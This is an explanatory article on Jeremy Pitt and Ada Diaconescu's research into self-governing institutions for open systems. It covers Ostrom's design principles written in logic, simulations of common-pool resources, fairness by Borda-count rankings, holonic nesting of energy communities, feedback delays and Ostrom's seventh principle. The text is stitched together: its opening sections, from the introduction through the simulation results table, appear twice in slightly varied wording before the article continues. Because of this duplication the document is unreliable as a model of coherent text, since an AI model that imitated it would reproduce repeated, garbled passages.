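# Jeremy Pitt and Ada Diaconescu on nested self-governing institutions for large systems

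## Ostrom's principles, holons and the problem of scale

Jeremy Pitt, of Imperial College London, and Ada Diaconescu, of Télécom Paris, are computer scientists who study how large systems of people and machines could govern themselves. They have written together since 2014, when they published *Holonic Institutions for Multi-scale Polycentric Self-governance*. Their central idea is that a small self-governing group can itself be a member of a larger self-governing group, and so on upwards. This idea combines Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities look after shared resources with Arthur Koestler's account of things that are both wholes and parts, and builds on simulations that Pitt ran with other colleagues.

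### A shared resource with nobody in charge

Suppose the houses on a street have solar panels and feed one battery. The stored energy is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that can run out. No one directs the households, and any of them might take more than its share or hold back what it produces. The same problem arises, with no people involved, among sensors that pool battery power and computers that lend each other idle processing time. In *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, a book chapter from about 2014, Pitt and Diaconescu call such systems open, meaning that they form without advance planning and no controller can compel their members to behave.

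A standard game shows why cheating pays. Each of n members holds one unit of something useful and contributes a share r of it, between 0 and 1. The payoff to member i is

u_i = (a/n)(r_1 + … + r_n) + b(1 − r_i), where a > b and a/n < b.

The first term is the member's equal share of the pool, where each unit is worth a. The second is the value of what the member kept. With ten members, a = 2 and b = 1, everyone gets 2 if all contribute in full and 1 if nobody contributes anything, but a member who gives nothing while the other nine contribute in full gets 2.8. Each member does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so the group ends up with half of what it could have had.

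The biologist Garrett Hardin reached a similar conclusion in 1968 about people who take from a shared stock. They exhaust it in the short term even though this is in nobody's long-term interest, a problem Hardin called the tragedy of the commons. The usual remedies are private ownership or control by an outside authority. In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis pointed out in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* that neither remedy helps the engineer of an open system, because the system would no longer be open if it were privatised, or distributed if it were centralised.

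Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel Prize for economics in 2009, had found a third way out by looking at what people do. In fieldwork and case studies from Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States, Ostrom found communities that had kept a shared resource going, some of them for generations. They did it with institutions, meaning sets of agreed rules on who may do what. Members can break such rules, unlike physical laws, and can also change them. Having an institution was no guarantee, since some failed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom set out eight design principles that marked the ones that lasted:

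1. **Clearly defined boundaries.** Everyone knows who may draw on the resource and where the resource begins and ends.
2. **Congruence.** The rules for taking and contributing fit local conditions.
3. **Collective-choice arrangements.** Those who live under the everyday rules take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
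5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and grow with the offence.
6. **Conflict-resolution mechanisms.** Members have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. **Minimal recognition of rights.** Outside authorities do not challenge the group's right to devise its own institutions.
8. **Nested enterprises.** Several layers share the work of governing a large resource, with local groups at the base.

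In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed later field studies and upheld the list with small changes, mainly splitting three of the principles in two.

### Six principles in logic

Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis wanted an electronic institution, meaning an institution written as a program. They wrote each of Ostrom's first six principles as a set of logical rules.

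Institutions do much of their work by convention, which ordinary program logic has no way to represent. A club's gatekeeper can make you a member by announcing that you are one, but a stranger who says the same words cannot. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot named this ability institutionalised power in 1996. A person who has it can create a fact by performing a recognised act, because of the role they hold. It differs from physical ability, since anyone can say the words, and from permission, since a gatekeeper may have the power to do something the rules forbid.

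To keep track of such facts Pitt and colleagues used the Event Calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Sergot published in 1986. It takes a list of events with their times and works out which facts hold at any given moment. A fact holds if some earlier event started it and no event since has ended it. In slightly simplified form, the rule for admitting a member has two parts:

- If G admits A at time T, and G has the power to admit A at T, then A is a member from T onwards.
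- G has the power to admit A at T if A has applied, G holds the role of gatekeeper, the institution admits people by fixed criteria, and A meets those criteria.

Suppose a household applies at time 1, a neighbour "admits" it at time 2, and the gatekeeper admits it at time 3. When queried, the program lists the household as a non-member at time 2, because the neighbour had no power to admit it, and as a member at time 4.

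The phrase "by fixed criteria" is a setting that the members can change. Under the other option, the gatekeeper decides alone and the last condition no longer applies. The method of expulsion is a second setting, either a vote of the members or one officer's discretion. Two settings with two values each make four possible rulebooks. Each rulebook is a specification instance, and together they form the specification space. When members vote to change a setting, they move the institution from one point in that space to another.

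Expulsion shows the difference between power and permission. Under the discretionary setting, the responsible officer has the power to expel any member, but has permission only when the member's record of sanctions has reached a set threshold. If the officer expels a blameless member, the expulsion breaks the rules but still takes effect. The remaining principles are treated similarly. Voting, reporting an offence, sanctioning and appealing all change institutional facts when the right role-holder performs them.

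### Switching the principles on

A specification in the Event Calculus can run directly as a program. For the experiment, though, the three researchers recoded the rules by hand as C++ functions, because each round generated too many events for the logic engine they had. (Pitt and Diaconescu's chapter has the rules running in Prolog, a logic programming language. The 2012 paper's own account is the one to trust.)

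The simulation had 120 agents, each a small piece of code with a fixed tendency to obey or cheat. A hundred were members of one institution, and twenty were outsiders who could physically reach the pool. Half of the outsiders stole from it in every run. The pool held at most 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 steps between low, moderate and high. Each member asked for about 50 units in nine steps out of ten. A cheating member took up to 20% more than its allocation. A run ended after 500 steps, or earlier if the pool ran dry or the last member left. Each set-up had 100 runs.

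| Members | Principles in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1 | Every pool empty after about 140 steps |
| All honest | 1–2 | A fifth of the institutions last more than twice as long |
| All honest | 1–3 | All reach the end |
| Half cheat, some err | 1–3 | Four fifths empty before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 |
| Half cheat, some err | 1–4 | Very few empty, but far more than 50 members expelled |
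| Half cheat, some err | 1–5 | None empty, and many more members stay |
| Half cheat, some err | 1–6 | Very few empty, and still more members stay |

I think the jump from the second row to the third comes mostly from speed rather than participation. Without the third principle, an outside manager chose the allocation method by the same reasoning the members would have used, but only once every 50 steps, while the members voted at every step. An outside manager who checked as often might have done just as well.

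## Ostrom's principles, holons and the problem of scale

Jeremy Pitt, of Imperial College London, and Ada Diaconescu, of Télécom Paris, are computer scientists who study how large systems of people and machines could govern themselves. They have written together since *Holonic Institutions for Multi-scale Polycentric Self-governance* (2014). Their central idea is that a small self-governing group can be a member of a larger self-governing group, and so on. This idea combines Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities look after shared resources with Arthur Koestler's account of things that are both wholes and parts. It also builds on simulations that Pitt ran with other colleagues.

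### A shared resource with nobody in charge

Suppose the houses on a street have solar panels and feed one battery. The stored energy is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that many can draw on and that can run out. No one directs the households, and any of them might take more than its share or hold back what it produces. The same problem arises without people when sensors pool battery power. In *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, a book chapter from about 2014, Pitt and Diaconescu call such systems open, meaning that they form without advance planning and no controller can compel the members to behave.

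A standard game shows why cheating pays. Each of n members holds one unit of something useful and contributes a share r of it, between 0 and 1. The payoff to member i is

u_i = (a/n)(r_1 + … + r_n) + b(1 − r_i), where a > b and a/n < b.

The first term is the member's equal share of the pool, in which each unit is worth a. The second is the value of what the member kept. With ten members, a = 2 and b = 1, everyone gets 2 if all contribute in full and 1 if nobody contributes. But a member who gives nothing while the other nine contribute in full gets 2.8. Each member does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, and the group ends up with half of what it could have had.

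In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin similarly concluded that people who take from a shared stock exhaust it in the short term, even though this is in nobody's long-term interest. He called this the tragedy of the commons. The usual remedies are private ownership or control by an outside authority. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis pointed out that neither helps the engineer of an open, distributed system, because private ownership would close the system and an outside authority would centralise it.

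Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel Prize for economics in 2009, had found another way out by looking at what people actually do. In Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States there were communities that had kept a shared resource going, some of them for generations. They did it with institutions, meaning sets of agreed rules on who may do what. Members can break such rules, unlike physical laws, and can also change them. Having an institution was no guarantee, since some failed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom set out eight design principles for institutions that last:

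1. Clearly defined boundaries: everyone knows who may draw on the resource, and where the resource begins and ends.
2. Congruence: the rules for taking and contributing fit local conditions.
3. Collective-choice arrangements: those who live under the everyday rules take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and grow with the offence.
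6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms: members have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Minimal recognition of rights: outside authorities do not challenge the group's right to devise its own institutions.
8. Nested enterprises: several layers share the work of governing a large resource, with local groups at the base.

A 2010 review by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás upheld Ostrom's principles with small changes, mainly splitting three of them in two.

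### Six principles in logic

Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis wanted an electronic institution, meaning an institution written as a program. They wrote each of Ostrom's first six principles as a set of logical rules.

Much of what happens in an institution depends on convention. A club's gatekeeper can make you a member by announcing that you are one, but a stranger who says the same words cannot. In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave a formal account of this ability, called institutionalised power, in which a role enables its holder to create a fact by performing a recognised act. It differs from physical ability, since anyone can say the words, and from permission, since a gatekeeper may have the power to do something that the rules forbid.

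To keep track of such facts Pitt and colleagues used the Event Calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Sergot published in 1986. It takes a list of events with their times and works out which facts hold at any given moment. A fact holds if some earlier event started it and no event since has ended it. In slightly simplified form, the rule for admitting a member has two parts:

- If G admits A at time T, and G has the power to admit A at T, then A is a member from then on.
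- G has the power to admit A at T if A has applied, G holds the role of gatekeeper, the institution admits applicants by fixed criteria, and A meets those criteria.

Suppose a household applies at time 1, a neighbour tries to admit it at time 2, and the gatekeeper admits it at time 3. A query about time 2 returns "not a member", because the neighbour had no power to admit members, and a query about time 4 returns "member".

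The phrase "by fixed criteria" is a setting that the members can change. If they do, the gatekeeper decides alone and the last condition no longer applies. The method of expulsion is a second setting, and its two values are a vote of the members and one officer's discretion. Two settings with two values each make four possible rulebooks. Each rulebook is a specification instance, and all four together form the specification space. When members vote to change a setting, they move the institution from one point in that space to another.

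The rules for expulsion distinguish power from permission. Under the discretionary setting, the responsible officer has the power to expel anybody, but has permission only when a member's sanctions have reached a set threshold. An officer who expels a blameless member breaks the rules, but the expulsion still takes effect. The other principles are treated similarly. Voting, reporting an offence, sanctioning and appealing all change institutional facts when the right role-holder performs them.

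### Switching the principles on

A specification in the Event Calculus can run directly as a program. For the experiment, though, the three researchers recoded the rules by hand as C++ functions; running the logic itself would have needed a faster engine for the number of events in each round. (Pitt and Diaconescu's chapter has these rules running in Prolog, a logic programming language. The 2012 paper's own account is the one to trust.)

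The simulation had 120 agents, each a small piece of code with some tendency to obey or cheat. A hundred were members of one institution and twenty were outsiders who could still physically reach the pool. Half the outsiders stole. The pool held at most 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 steps between low, moderate and high. Members asked for about 50 units each in nine steps out of ten, and a cheating member took up to 20% more than its allocation. A run ended after 500 steps, or earlier if the pool ran dry or no members remained. Each set-up had 100 runs.

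| Members | Principles in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1 | Every pool empty after about 140 steps |
| All honest | 1–2 | A fifth of the institutions last more than twice as long |
| All honest | 1–3 | All reach the end |
| Half cheat, some err | 1–3 | Four fifths empty before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 |
| Half cheat, some err | 1–4 | Very few empty, but far more than 50 members expelled |
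| Half cheat, some err | 1–5 | None empty, and many more members stay |
| Half cheat, some err | 1–6 | Very few empty, and still more members stay |

The jump from the second row to the third is at least partly due to more frequent decisions, rather than to participation itself. With the third principle, the members voted on the method of allocation at every step. Without it, an outside manager chose the method by the same reasoning, but only once every 50 steps. A manager who chose at every step might have done just as well.

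Monitoring could help or harm an institution, because each check of a member took 50 units from the pool. Checking a tenth of the members at every step used 500 units, on top of a total demand of about 4,500. In an honest population, with the first four principles in force, that extra drain emptied every pool before step 150. When half the members cheated, the same rate of checking saved about 70% of the institutions, but with only one member in a hundred checked, almost 95% failed before step 175.

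This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for an enduring electronic institution. Honest members did better without the fourth principle. The sixth kept more members in, but a few more pools ran out, since some deliberate cheats won their appeals and had less reason to reform. The researchers also added the principles in a fixed order, so they never tested graduated sanctions without a members' vote, for example. It is safer to conclude that in one institution of a hundred simple agents, rules like Ostrom's can keep a pool from running out despite a fair amount of cheating, if someone tunes them to the population.

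### Unfair each round, fair over the series

A shared pool of resources can survive even when its members think the shares are unjust. People who choose their own rules may well choose ones they think are fair, but a program contains no standard of fairness unless someone writes one in. Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth tried to add one in a 2012 conference paper and again in 2014, starting from the work of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher.

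In 1966 Rescher listed seven standards that people have proposed for dividing goods: equality, need, ability, effort, productivity, social utility, and supply and demand. He argued that none is adequate alone and that a just division treats people according to their legitimate claims. This requires working out which claims count in a given setting, how to combine them, and what to do when they conflict.

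Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, describe how the 2012 version worked. In every round each agent needs more than it can produce, so no round can satisfy everybody. Eight functions rank the agents, three for different aspects of equality and one each for five of the other standards. The remaining standard, ability, had no meaning in the game. Each ranking counts as a ballot in a Borda count, in which first place among n candidates earns n points, second place n − 1, and so on. The program multiplies each ranking's points by a weight, adds up each agent's points, and serves agents from the highest total down until the pool is empty.

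Pitt and Mertzani's lecture slides *Distributive Justice* (2024) include a small example with three agents and three equally weighted rankings. Each agent comes first once, but the third agent wins, with 2.3 points against 2 and 1.7, because it never comes last. After the round, the agents vote on the rankings themselves, which applies Ostrom's third principle to the meaning of fairness. A ranking with above-average support gains weight for the next round.

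Agents at the back of the queue can go without when the pool runs out. But an agent that has just received a full share drops in the equality rankings, so others move up. Pitt and colleagues measured fairness by applying the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality, to the fraction of its total demand that each agent had received. Single rounds were rather unfair, but the accumulated result was very fair, fairer than under strict rationing or fixed weights. Only the version with self-chosen weights produced a lasting group that benefited the agents who obeyed the rules.

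Some of this is built in, because rankings that favour agents with the least so far directly improve what the index measures. The proxies are also rough, since nobody can inspect an agent's real need. In Pitt and Mertzani's scheme, the need ranking favours agents that have asked for the least on average, which penalises those in real hardship as well as those that exaggerate. The larger doubt is whether people would accept the scheme, since a fair average over time does little for a household without heating tonight. Pitt and Diaconescu themselves note that someone may prefer a stable, somewhat unfair living to a perfectly fair one that fluctuates.

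### The two principles left out

Each simulation had either a single institution or several side by side that agents could choose between. The seventh and eighth principles concern institutions nested inside others, which neither simulation included.

The first six principles translate well into the Event Calculus because they concern acts that change facts, such as applying, voting, reporting or appealing. The eighth principle, which calls for nested enterprises, describes how institutions are related to one another. No single act creates that structure, and a list of events within one institution cannot express it. The seventh describes a relation between layers of the structure and needs at least two parties, a group and an authority above it. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis satisfied the seventh principle by default because their model had no outside authority to interfere. For the eighth,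 they left a placeholder by naming the institution in every rule so that later work could have more than one.

They did capture the layering of rules within a single group, which is easy to confuse with the layering of groups in nested enterprises. Ostrom distinguished between everyday rules (such as how much each member may take), collective-choice rules for changing them, and constitutional rules that settle who may decide. The 2012 logic covers the first two levels.

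The omission matters most in large systems. In a system of a hundred agents, everyone can vote at every step and one head can make every allocation. A national grid has millions of users in different conditions, and a single set of rules for all of them is hard to reconcile with Ostrom's second principle, that rules should suit local conditions. Pitt and Diaconescu add that larger systems have more conflicts between overlapping groups with different ideas of what is fair.

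### Koestler's holon

To design a structure that could grow, Pitt and Diaconescu used the holon, a concept the writer Arthur Koestler introduced in the 1960s. A holon is both a whole with its own aims and a part of something larger. A household, for example, runs its own affairs and is also part of a neighbourhood, which runs its own affairs and is part of a town. A system of holons nested in this way is called a holarchy.

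Pitt and Diaconescu saw two advantages in this arrangement. It lets a group detect and fix a problem at the lowest possible level without disturbing the rest, and it accommodates the aims of both the individual and the community. They also observed that living organisms, societies and economies all seem to rely on this kind of organisation. At this stage they were arguing from analogy, without a model or simulation of a holarchy, and they wrote only that a holarchy "seems essential" for managing scale.

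Pitt and Diaconescu named the dual nature of holons as a critical difficulty in building a holarchy. A holon controls its own resources, but it also serves the larger unit by following that unit's commands. Ostrom's seventh principle protects a group against outside authorities, and in a holarchy the outside authority is the larger institution to which the group belongs. Their chapter has no rule for deciding whether the holon's control or the larger unit's commands should take priority.

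## Energy communities nested inside larger ones

Diaconescu and Pitt proposed the holonic institution to address the problem of scale. It governs its own members and is also a member of a larger institution. For example, a neighbourhood energy scheme makes rules for its houses and has a seat in a district scheme, which makes rules for neighbourhoods. When the neighbourhood and the district want different things, they can bargain within this structure, but it does not settle who wins.

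### The parts of the design

Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu (2016), in *On the Minimal Recognition of Rights in Holonic Institutions*, restated the design, which has these parts:

- Inward regulation is how the institution governs its members. It includes the internal rules, and the procedures for applying and changing them.
- Outward regulation deals with the larger institution. It takes the institution's own goal and the larger institution's goal and merges them, through negotiation, into a compromise goal that the institution agrees to pursue.
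- A membrane controls membership, so that it is clear whom the rules bind.
- Feedback comes from the members and from the institution's own check on whether it is meeting its goal. It travels upwards one level at a time.

Every level has the same parts. The district scheme also has members, a membrane and a goal, and could itself join a regional scheme.

"Merging goals" is vague without a definition of a goal. In *A Generic Holonic Control Architecture ...* (2014), Frey, Diaconescu and colleagues defined a goal as a triple (V, S, T), where V is the condition to meet, S is the part of the system it applies to, and T is the time over which it applies. In one of their examples, a house must draw between 1 and 2 kW in every tenth of a second. Two goals conflict if their conditions are incompatible and they overlap in both S and T.

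A controller can translate a goal it receives into another kind, as when "comfort" becomes a temperature and the temperature becomes an amount of power. It can also split the goal into smaller ones for separate rooms, devices or periods. The smaller goals need not cover all of the original, since heating only some rooms may warm the entire house through the doors and walls.

In *Goal-Oriented Holonics for Complex System (Self-)Integration*, Diaconescu, Frey, Pitt and colleagues (2016) made goals the general link between levels. One holon sends another a request containing a goal, and the other replies. The researchers argued for this model with examples from existing systems.

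### Why this is not a chain of command

A holarchy resembles a company's organisation chart, but its upper levels can see and order less than those of an ordinary control hierarchy. In an ordinary hierarchy, as Frey and colleagues describe it, one controller watches the units below it, works out a plan and sends each unit its directives, and nothing shields the inside of a unit from outsiders. Each unit in a holarchy is closed, so the district manager deals with a house as a single consumer and cannot access its fridge unless the owner has signed a contract that allows it. A household that cares about privacy can accept or decline a request without giving a reason, because the reason might reveal what is going on inside the house.

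Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu also treat a holonic institution as an actor in its own right, even though individuals do all the acting, so it is more than a big job divided into smaller ones. When a neighbourhood's delegate votes in the district assembly, the vote counts as the neighbourhood's. The delegate is exercising institutionalised power, as the club's gatekeeper does, but one level up.

However, a closed unit can still be powerless. In *Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems*, Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues distinguish three ways to divide authority between levels. Under a top-down scheme, the upper level may consider input from below, but it makes the final decision. Under a bottom-up scheme, the upper level's plans are only recommendations. Under a "yoyo" scheme, proposals and responses travel up and down, perhaps several times, and each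 level revises its plans. The compromise goal of a holonic institution fits the yoyo scheme best, though the list of parts doesn't rule out a district whose plans always prevail.

EPOS, one of their examples of a yoyo scheme, is a method for scheduling things like household appliances. Each household's software draws up several possible plans and picks one. The choices add up level by level through a tree to a total for the whole system, which is then passed back down so that the households can choose again. Each resident sets a number for how much their own preferences count against the common goal. A large factory at the top of the tree would choose last, and its choice could be big enough to create new peaks in demand.

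Some refusals are also more binding than others. In an example about computers that take on work for others, Diaconescu and colleagues distinguish a "soft no", which comes with reasons and which the upper level may override, from a "hard no", which the upper level must accept. They note that a unit with a hard no could falsely claim to have nothing to spare. Houses and neighbourhoods could do the same, and privacy makes the problem worse because the district cannot check a refusal that comes without reasons. Groups are then tempted to hold back, as individuals were in the game in the previous section.

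### A cut of six kilowatts

The following example has three levels and uses invented figures. A district scheme's three member neighbourhoods are drawing 30, 40 and 50 kW on a cold evening, but the local supply can carry only 96 kW of that 120. The neighbourhoods' delegates voted last year that everyone would cut by the same percentage in a shortage, which tonight is 20%. So the district asks the smallest neighbourhood to go from 30 to 24 kW between six and eight o'clock.

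The neighbourhood's own goal is to keep homes warm and have cars charged by morning. Its delegate replies that it can keep demand to 24 kW until seven, but will need 27 kW after that. The district expects demand elsewhere to drop after seven, so it agrees. These limits are the compromise goal that outward regulation has produced.

Now the neighbourhood has to find 6 kW among its five houses. The table shows two rules the members might have chosen. Under the proportional rule, each house gives up the same fraction of what it can spare. Under the turn-taking rule, the houses that have given up least this month go first. House B helped out last week, so it goes last.

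| House | Draws now (kW) | Can spare (kW) | Gives up, proportional rule (kW) | Gives up, turn-taking rule (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The choice of rule matters a good deal to house B but not to the district, whose total is 24 kW either way. If the district had directly ordered every house to cut its use by 20%, the total would also have been 24 kW, but house C would have had to give up 1 kW it couldn't spare.

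A sixth house on the street never joined, so it is outside the neighbourhood's membrane, and the neighbourhood can't ask its owners for anything or count on them. If the owners apply, the members use their own rules to decide whether to admit them.

If house A's owner finds the car half charged in the morning and complains, the members can switch to the proportional rule at their next meeting without having to tell the district. If instead house C has to turn on another 1 kW heater during the hour of the cut, the neighbourhood can cover it because house B still has 2 kW to spare under the turn-taking rule. If the extra demand were 3 kW, the neighbourhood would be 1 kW short and would have to tell the district, which could then look for the missing kilowatt in the other two neighbourhoods.

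### Eight simulated houses

The closest thing to an experiment on this example is a simulation by Frey and colleagues, with one level of control inside each house and another for the district.

Each simulated house had six heaters, which used 200 W each when on, and five lamps, which used 100 W each, or 30 W when dimmed. Each device posted its planned power use on a shared schedule, with the label "flexible" or "non-flexible", and the house controller posted a limit for the total. Flexible devices cut back when the schedule showed too much load, without individual orders from a controller. A simple mechanism kept them from all reacting at once, which would have made the total swing back and forth.

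At the district level, by contrast, each house controller added up its devices' entries and published one figure for the house's consumption and one for its flexibility. A district manager watched these figures and sent orders such as "reduce". Flexible houses accepted the order and lowered their own limits.

The researchers first ran one house through three phases:

1. The limit was 800 W. When residents switched on several non-flexible lamps, the heaters cut back and the house stayed within its limit.
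2. The limit fell to 200 W after a signal from the district, which left room for one heater at a time. The six heaters took turns, and average consumption stayed close to the limit.
3. The limit was back at 800 W, the lamps were on again, and a cold spell set in. The residents had set a minimum temperature, so the heaters kept running and consumption rose abruptly.

They then connected eight such houses and lowered the district's limit step by step. The houses kept to each new limit until about 800 seconds into the run, when it became too low for them to meet.

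The cold spell shows a drawback of local autonomy. The house prioritized its residents' comfort over the power limit, as they had set it to do. If most houses did the same on the same night, the district would miss its target, which the researchers expected.

The simulation tests layered control of devices rather than self-chosen rules. Residents could set preferences, but nobody voted on the district's limit or how to share a cut, and nobody could change the procedure. The district level was an ordinary hierarchy with a manager at the top, although houses could decline its orders. Frey and colleagues also did not measure whether the layered design performs better than a single controller for all eight houses. They wrote that the results were not meant to validate the architecture, since one working implementation cannot do that. In 2016 Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu still listed a simulation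 of layered institutions as future work.

### Old news and lost detail

Every extra level in a nested system delays the information passing through it and removes some of the detail. Diaconescu has studied both effects in later work without Pitt, on what she and her colleagues call multi-scale feedback systems. In such a system, information from many small units merges into a summary, and the units then adjust to it.

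Di Felice, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Multi-Scale Feedback Systems*, name two ways detail disappears. The upper level may average the information it receives, or check it only occasionally. Some loss is intended, since no one at the top could process every reading from every house. But two neighbourhoods can report the same 30 kW draw when one is charging cars and the other is heating nurseries. People who represent a group have a similar problem because, as Diaconescu and colleagues point out, they learn about their members' lives from what others tell them, not from experience.

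Delay is easiest to see in a small model of workers and managers that Di Felice and colleagues describe. Workers choose between two kinds of task, middle managers add up the choices, and a top manager compares the totals with a target. The workers' choices reach the top in one step, but the response comes down one level per step, so workers react to conditions from two steps earlier.

In the energy example, a delay could make consumption fall too low and then rise too high. Suppose the houses report 30 kW at six o'clock, and the district asks them to cut 6 kW. By the time the request arrives, dinner is over and the houses are already down to 26 kW. If they still cut 6 kW, they end up at 20 kW, which is 4 kW less than the district intended. The district then sees spare capacity and lifts the limit, all the car chargers start again, and the total overshoots. A ceiling of 24 kW would be safer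 than an instruction to cut 6 kW, because a ceiling still makes sense when the reported figures are out of date.

Better information does not necessarily help. Di Felice and colleagues simulated 100 robots that had to spread themselves over four rooms in proportion to the objects in each room. In two versions, the robots estimated the numbers from their own sensing and messages from other robots. In a third, they received the true counts for their own room and the two next to it. In a fourth, they used random numbers. The robots with random numbers did worst, but those with true counts also did worse than those with rough estimates, probably because robots take time to move and the ones with true counts overreacted to problems that were already being solved.

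Another of their models is closer to an institution, because its members have to agree. Up to 30 agents each sampled their surroundings to estimate the size of a task, then reached a joint estimate by consensus. The task grew if the estimate was too low and shrank if it was too high. The run ended in collapse if the task's share of the environment reached 10% or 90%. Groups of fewer than 15 agents with moderate samples typically survived all 5,000 steps. Larger groups took longer to agree, and their decisions could come too late. The system also stayed stable when the researchers replaced consensus with the opinion of one randomly chosen agent, which took a single step, as long as the samples were very small. These estimates were very inaccurate, but they came so quickly that the errors cancelled out.

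None of these agents had rules to break or interests to defend, so the results bear only on the speed of institutions, not on their politics. They suggest that small groups are faster when they decide for themselves, which is an argument for nesting, but also against adding levels that every decision must pass through. A neighbourhood that can cover a missing kilowatt on its own avoids the delay of asking the district first.

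The acceptable delay depends on the system. Mellodge, Diaconescu and Di Felice (2021), in *Timing Configurations Affect the Macro-Properties of Multi-Scale Feedback Systems*, varied the timing in two layered models, one of linked oscillators and one of cells that update by simple rules. Changing the timing significantly altered how the whole system behaved, although quite different timings could also produce the same behaviour. A designer therefore has some freedom in choosing the timing but still has to take it into account.

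### One parent or several

Diaconescu and Pitt presented holonic institutions as a way to achieve polycentric governance, in which several decision centres, which may overlap, replace a single one. Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu cite a similar real case, the rice terraces of Bali, where farmers have to balance water shortages against pests. If everyone plants at once, the pests starve between harvests, but everyone needs water at the same time. A network of water temples coordinates the planting, acting as a middle layer between the individual farmer and the region.

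Nesting alone does not make a system polycentric, though, because that depends on how authority is divided between the levels. If the district can overrule every neighbourhood on everything, the district is the only centre. Diaconescu and colleagues write that an upper level can constrain communities so tightly that their right to organise themselves becomes irrelevant, or it can be so weak that the communities fail to coordinate, as countries often do over pollution. They also sketch a middle course for electricity, in which a government sets the voltage and frequency but leaves prices inside a local grid to the community.

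Overlap is a harder problem. In a strict nest, each unit belongs to exactly one larger unit, as a house belongs to one neighbourhood and the neighbourhood to one district. Ostrom's centres of decision can overlap. The owner of house A might also belong to a car club whose members across the city lend their batteries to the grid. On the evening of the cut, the neighbourhood would want the car to stop charging, but the club would want it full by seven.

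The 2016 design leaves room for a house to belong to two larger institutions but does not deal with that case. Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu write of an institution's larger institutions in the plural, and their definition of an institution, by its members, current rulebook and local circumstances, does not stop a house from being on two membership lists. Their formal rules, however, involve only one larger institution at a time. They also call for separate ways of resolving conflicts within a holon, between neighbouring holons, and between an inner and an outer one. A disagreement between a house's two larger institutions does not fit well into any of these, particularly if no higher body has authority over both.

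The house is a holon too, so its outward regulation could merge its own goal with those of both the neighbourhood and the club. That may work for the house if a compromise exists, but it can mislead everyone above it. If house A can spare 4 kW and offers it to both the neighbourhood and the club, and both pass their totals upwards, the grid operator counts 8 kW of flexibility where there are only 4. In a strict nest, this double counting cannot happen because each kilowatt is reported upwards by only one route. Overlapping institutions would need a shared record of what each member has already promised, which would mean giving up some of the privacy that the closed units provide.

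Fairness raises the same difficulty. In the scheme from the previous section, shares that were unfair in any one round evened out over time because the program had a full record of what each agent had received. But suppose the neighbourhood spares the houses with the greatest need, while the car club rewards members who contribute most. A household with modest needs and an old battery could come last in both. Each group would be fair by its own standard and records, and neither would see that the same household keeps losing. Pitt and Diaconescu noted such clashes in their early book chapter but left them unresolved.

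## When an outer institution objects to an inner one's rules

Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu explain what Ostrom's seventh principle protects with an example in which the members of a group agree on a fine of 5 euros for a first offence, 10 euros for a second, and execution for a third. An outer institution, such as the state, can reject this list because executing people is illegal. But it can't take away the group's right to set penalties, so the members can meet again and agree on a different penalty for a third offence.

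In their earlier book chapter, Pitt and Diaconescu paraphrased the principle as autonomy, meaning that whatever rules the members agree on, "no external authority can overrule them". On that reading, the state would have to tolerate the executions. By 2016 they considered such wording somewhat inaccurate and thought that work on single institutions had underestimated the principle.

Under the new reading, an outer institution may reject any particular rule, so it could reject every option but one and make the inner institution's right to choose worthless. The word "minimal" in the principle's name suggests a lower limit on that right, but it is hard to say where the limit lies.

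### Bali and Port Lameron

Pitt, Jiang and Diaconescu give two human examples. The principle held in Bali, where the water temples coordinate planting through prayer and signalling, but failed in Canada, where the federal government insisted on a single fisheries policy and overrode local arrangements that suited the place and the season. They write that local fish stocks and industries collapsed as a result.

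Ostrom drew on the case of Port Lameron, a pseudonym for three neighbouring communities in Nova Scotia, Canada. In the 1970s the fishers there divided the nearby waters into zones for different kinds of gear. They punished rule-breakers by shunning them or destroying their equipment. In 1977 Canada claimed the waters out to 200 miles, and the federal government treated the fishing grounds as open to all, as if the local rules did not exist. Ostrom called the port's self-governance fragile, partly for this reason.

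In *Weak feedbacks, governance mismatches, and the robustness of social-ecological systems*, Barnett and Anderies (2014) revisited the fishery and found that its local rules had weakened, much as Ostrom expected. Fishers complained that others no longer kept to the "gentlemen's agreement" on trap spacing, and a federal boundary line cut them off from part of their ancestral grounds. In 1983, about a hundred fishers burned and sank two government patrol vessels in a regional dispute over trap limits. The government has consulted fishers since then, but 61% of those surveyed seldom or never went to their organisations' meetings, and many said they had no say in the decisions anyway.

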